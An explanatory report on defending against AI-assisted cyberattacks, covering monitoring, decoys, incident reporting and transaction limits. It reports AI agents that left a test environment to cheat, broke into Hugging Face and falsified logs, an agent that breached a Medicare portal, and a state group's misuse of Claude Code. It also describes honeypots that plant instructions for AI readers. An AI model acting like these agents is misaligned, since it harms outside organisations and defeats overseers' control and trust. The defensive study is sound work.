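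Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different software. A company that runs its own web service can repair the only copy that matters within minutes, and browsers and phones with automatic updates are almost as quick to fix. AI should favour defenders there if they get capable models no later than attackers do. Hospital equipment, cheap routers and old, unmaintained websites are often patched late or never, so better flaw-finding mostly gives attackers more ways in. The PHP emergency involved both kinds of software. Large hosts could patch before most attackers knew what to look for, but nine days after the release, Whittaker reported that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched.

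Finding more flaws by itself therefore helps defenders less than installing patches faster would. It also makes more work for the projects that have to write the patches. Whittaker notes that reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large companies that depend on PHP don't pay their share. A company that donates an AI scan but no developer time may only add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

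Adkins and colleagues suggest that organisations could eventually use AI agents to find and patch flaws in their software without waiting for its maker. This might protect products whose makers have stopped issuing updates. But a hospital that patched a machine this way would be using a modified version that the manufacturer had never tested, and nobody has settled who is liable if the patch makes the machine fail.

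## Monitoring, decoys and shared warnings

An unpatched flaw may let an attacker in, but the attacker then needs time to find something valuable and copy it. A defender who notices in time can cut the connection, replace stolen passwords and warn whoever may be attacked next.

Different defenders can see different parts of an attack. An online shop sees every request to its own servers and may also rate how suspicious visitors' browsers and behaviour look. A security company that protects thousands of websites can recognise when one visitor tries all of them, though it knows less about what is normal at each. An AI company can read the instructions customers give its models, which may reveal an attack more plainly than the resulting traffic does, but it cannot monitor an attacker who downloads a model and runs it independently.

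### From logs to alerts

Monitoring starts with logs, the records that servers, login systems and firewalls keep of each event.

1. A central system collects the logs and lines them up by time.
2. Software compares them with fixed rules, such as "twenty failed logins followed by a successful one", and with what each user or machine normally does. A match raises an alert.
3. The software groups alerts that may belong together, for example an odd login and a large download by the same account, and ranks the groups by urgency.
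4. An analyst investigates the most urgent groups and decides whether to act, for instance by disconnecting a server.

Grouping and ranking are necessary because attacks are so rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is part of an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Ten million requests include 100 attacks. The detector catches 99 of them and also raises about 10,000 false alarms, or about 100 for each real one. If *π* is the share of requests that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks caught and *f* the share of honest requests flagged, the chance that an alert is real is

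*tπ* / (*tπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

which is about 1% here. Since *π* is tiny, reducing *f* helps far more than raising *t*.

| Detector (invented figures, 10 million requests) | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 0.1% | almost 100 | 10,000 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 99 | 100 |
| Two detectors like the first, which must agree | 98 | 10 |

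At five minutes per alert, analysts would need more than 800 hours to review the first detector's alerts. The figures in the last row hold only if the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, but a company's own security test may well set off both.

An AI company can also count flags per customer. Suppose a detector flags 1% of an attacker's requests and 0.1% of an ordinary customer's. One flag is weak evidence, but after 3,000 requests the attacker has about 30 flags and the ordinary customer about three. If flags occur independently, an alarm at 15 would catch more than 99% of attackers and fewer than one ordinary customer in a million. At two requests a second, an attacker would reach 3,000 requests in 25 minutes. If the attacker split the work among 100 accounts, most accounts would have no flags, so the company would have to link them to detect the attack. The alarm would also flag honest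 security testers as reliably as criminals.

### Decoys and planted credentials

A decoy server, or honeypot, avoids much of the false-alarm problem because nobody has an honest reason to use it. A company might put a fake payroll server on its internal network and tell no one. Any connection to it probably comes from an intruder, an employee who connected by mistake or the company's own scanning software, and the company can set the alarm to ignore the scanner.

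Planted credentials work the same way. A company leaves a fake password or access key in a file where an intruder would look. It gives no access, but any attempt to use it raises an alarm. This works well against agents, which often get in by reusing exposed credentials. In the Hugging Face break-in, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and checked what they could do, a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. If one of the 14 had been a planted key, that check would have given the company a day's warning.

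Other traps waste the visitor's time. LaBrea, a program from 2001, answered worms that contacted unused addresses and held their connections open. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, introduced in March 2025, leads crawlers that ignore a website's rules into a maze of AI-written pages that people wouldn't normally see. A simple crawler needs few resources to process these pages. They are probably more expensive for an agent's user, who pays for an AI model to read each one, but a capable agent may soon detect the trap.

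*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues (2021), describes a controlled experiment in which more than 130 professional security testers attacked practice networks, some with decoys and some without. The researchers told some testers in each group that they might encounter deception. Decoys combined with a warning hindered the attackers most. A company therefore needn't keep its use of decoys secret, as long as it doesn't reveal which machines are decoys. However, the testers were working on an exercise, and a spy with months available might be more patient.

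### Finding AI agents with decoys

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built a decoy to find out how often AI agents attack servers on the open internet. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes the decoy, a fake server with a remote login service, reachable at ten internet addresses and under domain names that looked sensitive. The server used two tests to tell agents from other visitors.

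- **Hidden instructions:** Text on the server told any AI model reading it to do something extra, such as entering a command that included the first US president's name. An ordinary bot can't understand this, but a person can.
- **Response time:** The researchers' own agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type.

In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents. Reworr and Volkov describe two of these. One followed the instructions with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, so it passed both tests. The other often took more than ten seconds between commands, and they think it was probably a person who happened to follow the instructions.

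Eight detections are too few for a firm estimate, and the true number could be lower or higher. A test that mistook one ordinary attempt in a million for an AI would produce about eight false detections even if no AI agents were present. But the test would also have missed any agent that ignored the hidden instructions, and would have taken one that spent ten seconds reasoning for a human. The decoy covered only one type of service, and its results date from before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported in autumn 2026.

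Later decoys go beyond counting and try to interfere with attacking agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reviews several. Mantis plants instructions that make an attacking agent sabotage its own work. AgentSnare adds fake files and services based on what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap gives false answers that build on one another. The last two aim to keep the agent busy and away from the real target. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes luring the attacker into an isolated copy of a system.

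Some agents can recognise a decoy and leave. *Say Shibboleth* cites a study that let attacking agents skip any machine they suspected. *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for testing web decoys against hacking agents, therefore normally lets the agents report a decoy and quit. Its decoys use an AI model to write their replies, so it also limits each side to $10 of AI use per run. Wasting an attacker's time with AI-written replies costs the defender money too, whereas a planted password costs almost nothing until someone tries it.

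Mantis also has a mode that leads the agent to compromise the attacker's machine. This could easily hurt a bystander. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked partly from an application belonging to another company's customer, so a counterattack could have damaged an innocent party's machine.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

AI companies monitor their own customers for abuse, and the best-documented case so far was discovered this way. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them.

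The attackers had hidden their purpose by posing as security testers and splitting the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. This fits the arithmetic of counting flags per customer, since the suspicious pattern appears only when someone looks at many requests together. The agents made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, which no human team could match. (In its summary of the case, Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.)

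Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. Afterwards, Anthropic expanded its detection, improved the software that recognises hacking requests, and began prototyping a system to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

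The case shows that an AI company can detect an attack spread over many victims, none of whom could see the whole campaign. Anthropic's account gives no starting date, so it is harder to judge how quickly the company did so. The attackers had already breached some organisations by the time Anthropic banned them, and Anthropic believes they had handed their access to other teams for longer operations. Closing the Claude accounts wouldn't have removed those teams, so the victims still needed a warning. Anthropic shared information privately, but its public account doesn't list internet addresses or files that other organisations could look for in their own logs.

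### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards off, when the agents got out of the test environment in search of ways to cheat and broke into Hugging Face. This was not misuse, since no customer asked for it, but Hugging Face knew none of this at the time and had to respond as it would to any attacker.

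According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. Within 13 hours of first running code on one machine, they had administrative control over several groups of servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the last action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The agents had therefore been inside for around two days.

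Hugging Face's monitoring produced warnings over the weekend. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery of the break-in to an AI system that sorts security alerts and had connected several of them. According to noze's summary of the company's later timeline, several tools had raised alerts, but nobody had given them enough priority, and they weren't connected while the agents were spreading. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the alerts only near the end. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the company's defences had blocked many earlier attempts over several days without anyone following up. Kaspersky, which sells security products, recommends automatically raising the priority of blocked attempts when their number suddenly increases.

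Hugging Face then had to find out what the agents had touched. Its staff first asked commercial AI models to analyse the logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The analysis helped them choose which passwords and keys to replace. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest.

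The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the longer timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions. According to that timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test they were taking.

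### How the two companies found the connection

OpenAI received warnings before Hugging Face did. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced the scanning to the test but advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised service offline but resumed such tests two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

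Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected, as any customer might. OpenAI's next internal alert, on 19 July, concerned an attack on its own systems. While investigating that attack, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response to the attack. It had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account in its logs. Neither company could easily have made the connection alone, but comparing a few such details was enough to establish it. OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' role on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

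OpenAI then disabled the test and cut off or restricted the research environment's network access. By 25 July it had stopped using the experimental model mainly responsible. It later planned stronger monitoring and a centralised process for handling incidents. It also let Hugging Face join Trusted Access for Cyber, which may help with the next log analysis.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days working at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motive from its logs, and inferred that they wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that the agents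 mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could redact the text. The researchers also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records evaluated, though only on a small scale. Defenders should therefore keep logs where an intruder can't change them.

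### The Medicare portal and the cost of delay

Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, apparently learned of a break-in only when OpenAI told it. An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

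| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has found and documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

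OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, which helps explain the first 54 days of the delay. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew whom to warn. It then sent the warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. and sat in the inbox for almost 36 hours.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or credentials, or deleted anything. But for 83 days Services Australia didn't know about a flaw that anyone else could have found and used. If the agent had taken passwords, they could have stayed valid throughout. Late warnings can also make an investigation harder, because many organisations delete old logs to save space.

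The delay also drew criticism from Australia's prime minister (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). On 28 September OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response (OpenAI, 2026, *How we will do better for Australia*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

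### Who has to report, and to whom

Companies can warn each other by sharing technical traces, such as an attacker's internet addresses or stolen credentials, either directly or through industry groups. Other companies can then search their own logs for these traces. Companies can also report an incident to a government agency, which may recognise that several victims have the same attacker. The exchange between OpenAI and Hugging Face shows how useful a few specific traces can be. It is also important to reach someone who will act, as the Medicare email shows. A phone call to the agency's round-the-clock security centre might have saved a day and a half.

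Incident-reporting laws mostly require the organisation under attack to report. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires many important organisations to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Such rules don't help when the victim doesn't know about the incident. When an agent causes harm without being told to, the company running it may be the only one with evidence, so it would need a duty to report as well. If OpenAI had had to warn Services Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the agency would have heard 26 days earlier. The deadline wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, and a duty to report may make companies less willing to look for incidents.

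Fast reports also contain mistakes and gaps. Hugging Face couldn't name the attacker in its first statement, and the details that identified OpenAI's agents came days later. METR has proposed handling this with narrow initial investigations that would quickly establish basic facts, while a full investigation of why the agents misbehaved could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

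Voluntary sharing depends on companies not regretting it. Wijk and colleagues admit that, while drafting their report, they considered whether harsh treatment might discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators again, and that this influenced some of their decisions. They still stand by their conclusions. A legal duty to share would reduce this pressure on investigators, because a company couldn't avoid an investigation by keeping quiet.

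Too many reports can also cause trouble. If every AI company forwarded every suspicious event, agencies would face the same problem as the analyst with 100 false alarms for each real one, or PHP's volunteers with their backlog of invalid reports. A useful warning names the affected system, includes evidence the recipient can check, and reaches someone who can disconnect that system.

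## Caps, delays and ways to undo harmful actions

An agent that has got into a bank account can send a transfer within seconds, so even a quick warning may come too late. The bank can prepare by limiting transfers, whoever requests them.

### Limits that apply to everyone

A service may be unable to tell a customer from an agent running in the customer's own browser. Loosemore therefore advises treating a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person is at the keyboard. The service can then restrict any action that could do serious damage, without guessing whether a person or an agent is taking it. Unlike narrow permissions, these limits also restrain agents that don't identify themselves.

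A spending cap limits how much money can leave an account in a day, and a waiting period gives the owner time to object. The service can also ask the owner for a fresh confirmation, preferably on a separate device and showing the amount and the payee, as strong customer authentication already does for many payments. A company can require a second employee to approve large transfers. Receipts show the owner what happened, and they are more useful when the action can be reversed.

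Unlike a cap, confirmation depends on the owner paying attention. It is the weakest of these measures if the agent also controls the owner's phone, or if prompts arrive so often that the owner approves them without reading them.

### A stolen account with and without limits

Suppose an agent gets into an account that holds £12,000. The bank may cap transfers at £1,000 in any 24 hours, hold each transfer to a new payee for 24 hours, or do both. The agent sends as much as it can as early as it can. If the owner reports the theft after *T* hours and the bank cancels every transfer it is still holding, the loss with both limits is

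min(£12,000, £1,000 × ⌊*T*/24⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number.

| Protection (all figures invented) | Owner reports after 10 hours | After 60 hours | After 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £12,000 | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Daily cap | £1,000 | £3,000 | £12,000 |
| 24-hour hold | £0 | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Both | £0 | £2,000 | £12,000 |

An agent can't exceed the cap by acting faster, but the amount lost still depends on how quickly the owner responds. The bank should therefore alert the owner as soon as a hold begins, through a channel the agent can't read or delete. It also has to delay changes to the cap and to the owner's phone number, or the agent will make those changes first.

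A cap on each account doesn't limit how many accounts an agent can take money from. An agent that gets into 1,000 accounts could still take £1,000 from each, or £1 million in total, on the first day.

When criminals broke into British bank accounts and transferred money out, the average loss per case fell from about £4,250 in 2024 to £2,770 in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The number of cases rose by 11% to 37,646, but total losses fell by 27%. The average fell in both internet and mobile banking, so a shift towards smaller mobile thefts can't explain all of the drop. Caps and holds may have helped, as may better fraud detection, but the figures don't show the cause.

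### Checking the payee's name

When a customer in the UK sets up a transfer, their bank checks with the receiving bank whether the payee's name matches the account details entered. If they don't match, the customer sees a warning but can usually still pay. The largest banking groups introduced these checks in 2020. They now cover more than 99% of transfers through Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*.

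The checks should work best against invoice fraud, in which a criminal poses as a real supplier and gives new account details. They should be less effective against purchase scams, where the victim knows the name only from the fake seller. UK Finance's figures are consistent with this pattern.

| Losses, in £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate scams | 68.8 | 56.7 | 50.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
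| Purchase scams | 51.1 | 64.1 | 85.9 | 98.7 | 118.1 |
| All scams in which the victim made the transfer | 420.7 | 583.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

Invoice fraud fell by 40% in five years while purchase scams more than doubled. But comparable figures begin only in 2020, the year the checks started, so there is no clear baseline from before the checks. Better email security and staff training could also have reduced invoice fraud, and the growth of online marketplaces could have increased purchase scams.

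In its 2021 review, *Confirmation of Payee*, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) found clear evidence that the checks had reduced payments sent to the wrong account by mistake, but thought it only "likely" that they had limited a rise in scams. It reported that fraudsters had persuaded victims to ignore the warnings or directed them to banks outside the scheme. The checks also give almost no protection against an agent that already controls the paying account, because the agent's user can supply the name that matches the receiving account.

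### Delayed transfers and compulsory refunds

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a transfer for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has deceived the payer. Before that, they had to process transfers by the end of the next business day, as MoneyWeek's *Banks given additional 72 hours to investigate suspicious payments* explains. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that a payment isn't suspicious just because it is unusual. The bank must use the delay to investigate, for instance by contacting the payer, and may try to talk them out of paying.

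Three weeks earlier, the UK had made banks refund most victims of such scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, estimates that scam losses over Faster Payments in the following year were £73 million, or 21%, lower than in 2023.

UK Finance, by contrast, reports a 19% rise in 2025. Both figures can be right because Frontier Economics counts scams by the date of the payment and UK Finance by the date the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concern older payments. This delay also makes the 21% fall weak evidence about scams that victims are slow to report.

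Frontier Economics credits the refund rule with at least part of the fall. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve without a new rule, but several firms also told the evaluators they had invested because they would otherwise have to pay.

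The effect of the delays is unknown. Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* lists both the delay law and the name checks as outside its scope. The name checks were also extended to more firms that October, so three measures changed within a month.

Some fraud probably moved to international transfers, which the refund rule doesn't cover. Losses on these transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics also found some evidence that fraudsters now ask for several smaller payments instead of one large one, a likely response to checks on large amounts.

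### Runaway trading software

Stock markets offer evidence about software that causes harm without being instructed to. On 6 May 2010, an investment firm's program began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on future share prices. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program sold at a rate based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other traders' programs rapidly resold the contracts to one another, which raised the volume and made the firm's program sell faster.

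The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Individual shares had no such pause, and some briefly sold for a penny. This "flash crash" is encouraging evidence for pauses, but it is a single case, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the pause. A trader also later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market, including on that day, so the crash wasn't purely an accident.

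In November 2010, the SEC required brokers to check orders against preset financial limits before sending them to an exchange. In August 2012, old code on one of Knight Capital's eight servers kept sending orders because technicians had updated only the other seven. In 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and it lost over $460 million. According to the SEC, the account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any automatic control.

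Since 2013, US exchanges have also kept each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

Studies disagree about whether pauses calm prices. In a 1994 paper, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin found that prices on the New York Stock Exchange were 50% to 115% more volatile on the first full day after a halt than after similar moments when trading continued. Halts often coincide with important news, which could explain some of the difference. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that traders may rush to sell before a pause begins, which makes the pause more likely. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, and the pauses made some funds harder to price.

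A pause may therefore do little to settle people's disagreement about what a share is worth, but it gives someone time to switch off faulty software. At Knight's rate of loss, stopping after one minute would have saved about $450 million.

### Waiting before installing new software

Developers' tools often install new versions of other people's packages automatically, even when a criminal has taken over the package. With a waiting period, or "cooldown", the tool ignores any version less than, say, three days old, which gives others time to discover an attack before the tool installs it.

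AWS, Amazon's cloud company, lists how long five recent malicious releases remained a danger.

| Package | Date of attack | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Nx | August 2025 | 4–5 hours |
| axios | March 2026 | 2–3 hours |
| Bitwarden CLI | April 2026 | 93 minutes |
| TanStack | May 2026 | 30 minutes |
| node-ipc | May 2026 | Under 24 hours |

A one-day wait would have avoided all five. It would also have changed many developers' habits. AWS cites a finding that 54% of JavaScript applications install at least one package within a day of its release.

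The list is biased in favour of waiting because it contains only attacks that somebody caught quickly. In 2024, a backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils went unnoticed for about five weeks. Attackers could also write malware that stays inactive until the usual wait is over. If everyone waited, fewer early users would notice a problem. However, AWS says that researchers and automated scanners usually find these packages, and they don't need to wait.

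Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a cooldown doesn't distinguish urgent fixes from attacks. The objection is sound, though Sonatype sells competing protection. A tool can reduce the problem by exempting releases that fix flaws listed in a public catalogue. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* adds that waiting doesn't help with accidental flaws in packages that have been available for years.

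Cooldowns have spread quickly anyway. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, offered them as an option in July 2025 (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package managers need to cool down*) and now waits three days by default before proposing a routine update (Willison, 2026).

### Undoing what an agent did

The rollbacks that Chan and colleagues propose could, for example, reverse a mistaken change to employees' pay. The simplest kind restores a saved copy of the old data. If an agent changes 400 delivery addresses at a shop and staff send 30 parcels before anyone notices, the shop can restore all the addresses from its saved copy, but it can't recall the parcels as easily. Like logs, the saved copy has to be kept where the agent can't access it.

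Someone still has to decide when to undo an action, a question Chan and colleagues treat separately. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. They let most of Knight's trades stand because the people on the other side had traded in good faith at more ordinary prices. Making payments easy to reverse would also tempt dishonest buyers to take their money back after receiving the goods.

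Bank transfers become hard to reverse once the thief moves the money on. In the first year of the UK's refund rule, the victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims. Victims got back much more than that, but most of it was the banks' own money, and the thieves kept what wasn't recovered. Refunds compensate victims, but they make the crime less profitable only by giving banks a reason to prevent it.

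Most cryptocurrency transfers have no operator who can cancel them, although an exchange can sometimes freeze the money if it arrives there. Data leaks are even harder to undo, because a company can't replace a patient's medical history the way it can a stolen password, or make a buyer delete a copy. Actions like these have to be limited in advance, for example by capping how many records one account can download in a day.

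### What honest users pay in delay

Fraud is rare enough that holding every transfer would be very wasteful. Frontier Economics found that after October 2024, scams accounted for £116 of every £1 million sent. At that rate, a bank that delayed every transfer would hold up about £8,600 of legitimate payments for each £1 of fraud. If it instead held only the most suspicious 0.5% of payments by value and caught half the fraud, it would still delay about £85 of legitimate payments for each £1 of fraud it caught.

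Nobody knows what share of held payments are honest. In the technical volume of its evaluation, Frontier Economics reports that firms supplied no comparable data on this or on how many payments they hold. Firms said they had added warnings, questions and freezes. They were most worried about business customers, for whom a delay can mean late wages or a disrupted property purchase. Freezing a whole account can be worse, as it was for one scam victim who could barely leave home and relied on online banking.

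The FCA says a bank must cover interest and charges that result directly from a delay, such as a late-payment fee, but not wider losses, such as a missed investment. Honest customers therefore bear part of the cost of delays.

Banks can reduce the burden by holding only large payments to new payees and letting regular bills and wages go through. A customer buying a house could confirm the solicitor's account details a week early, so that the hold ends before the money is due.
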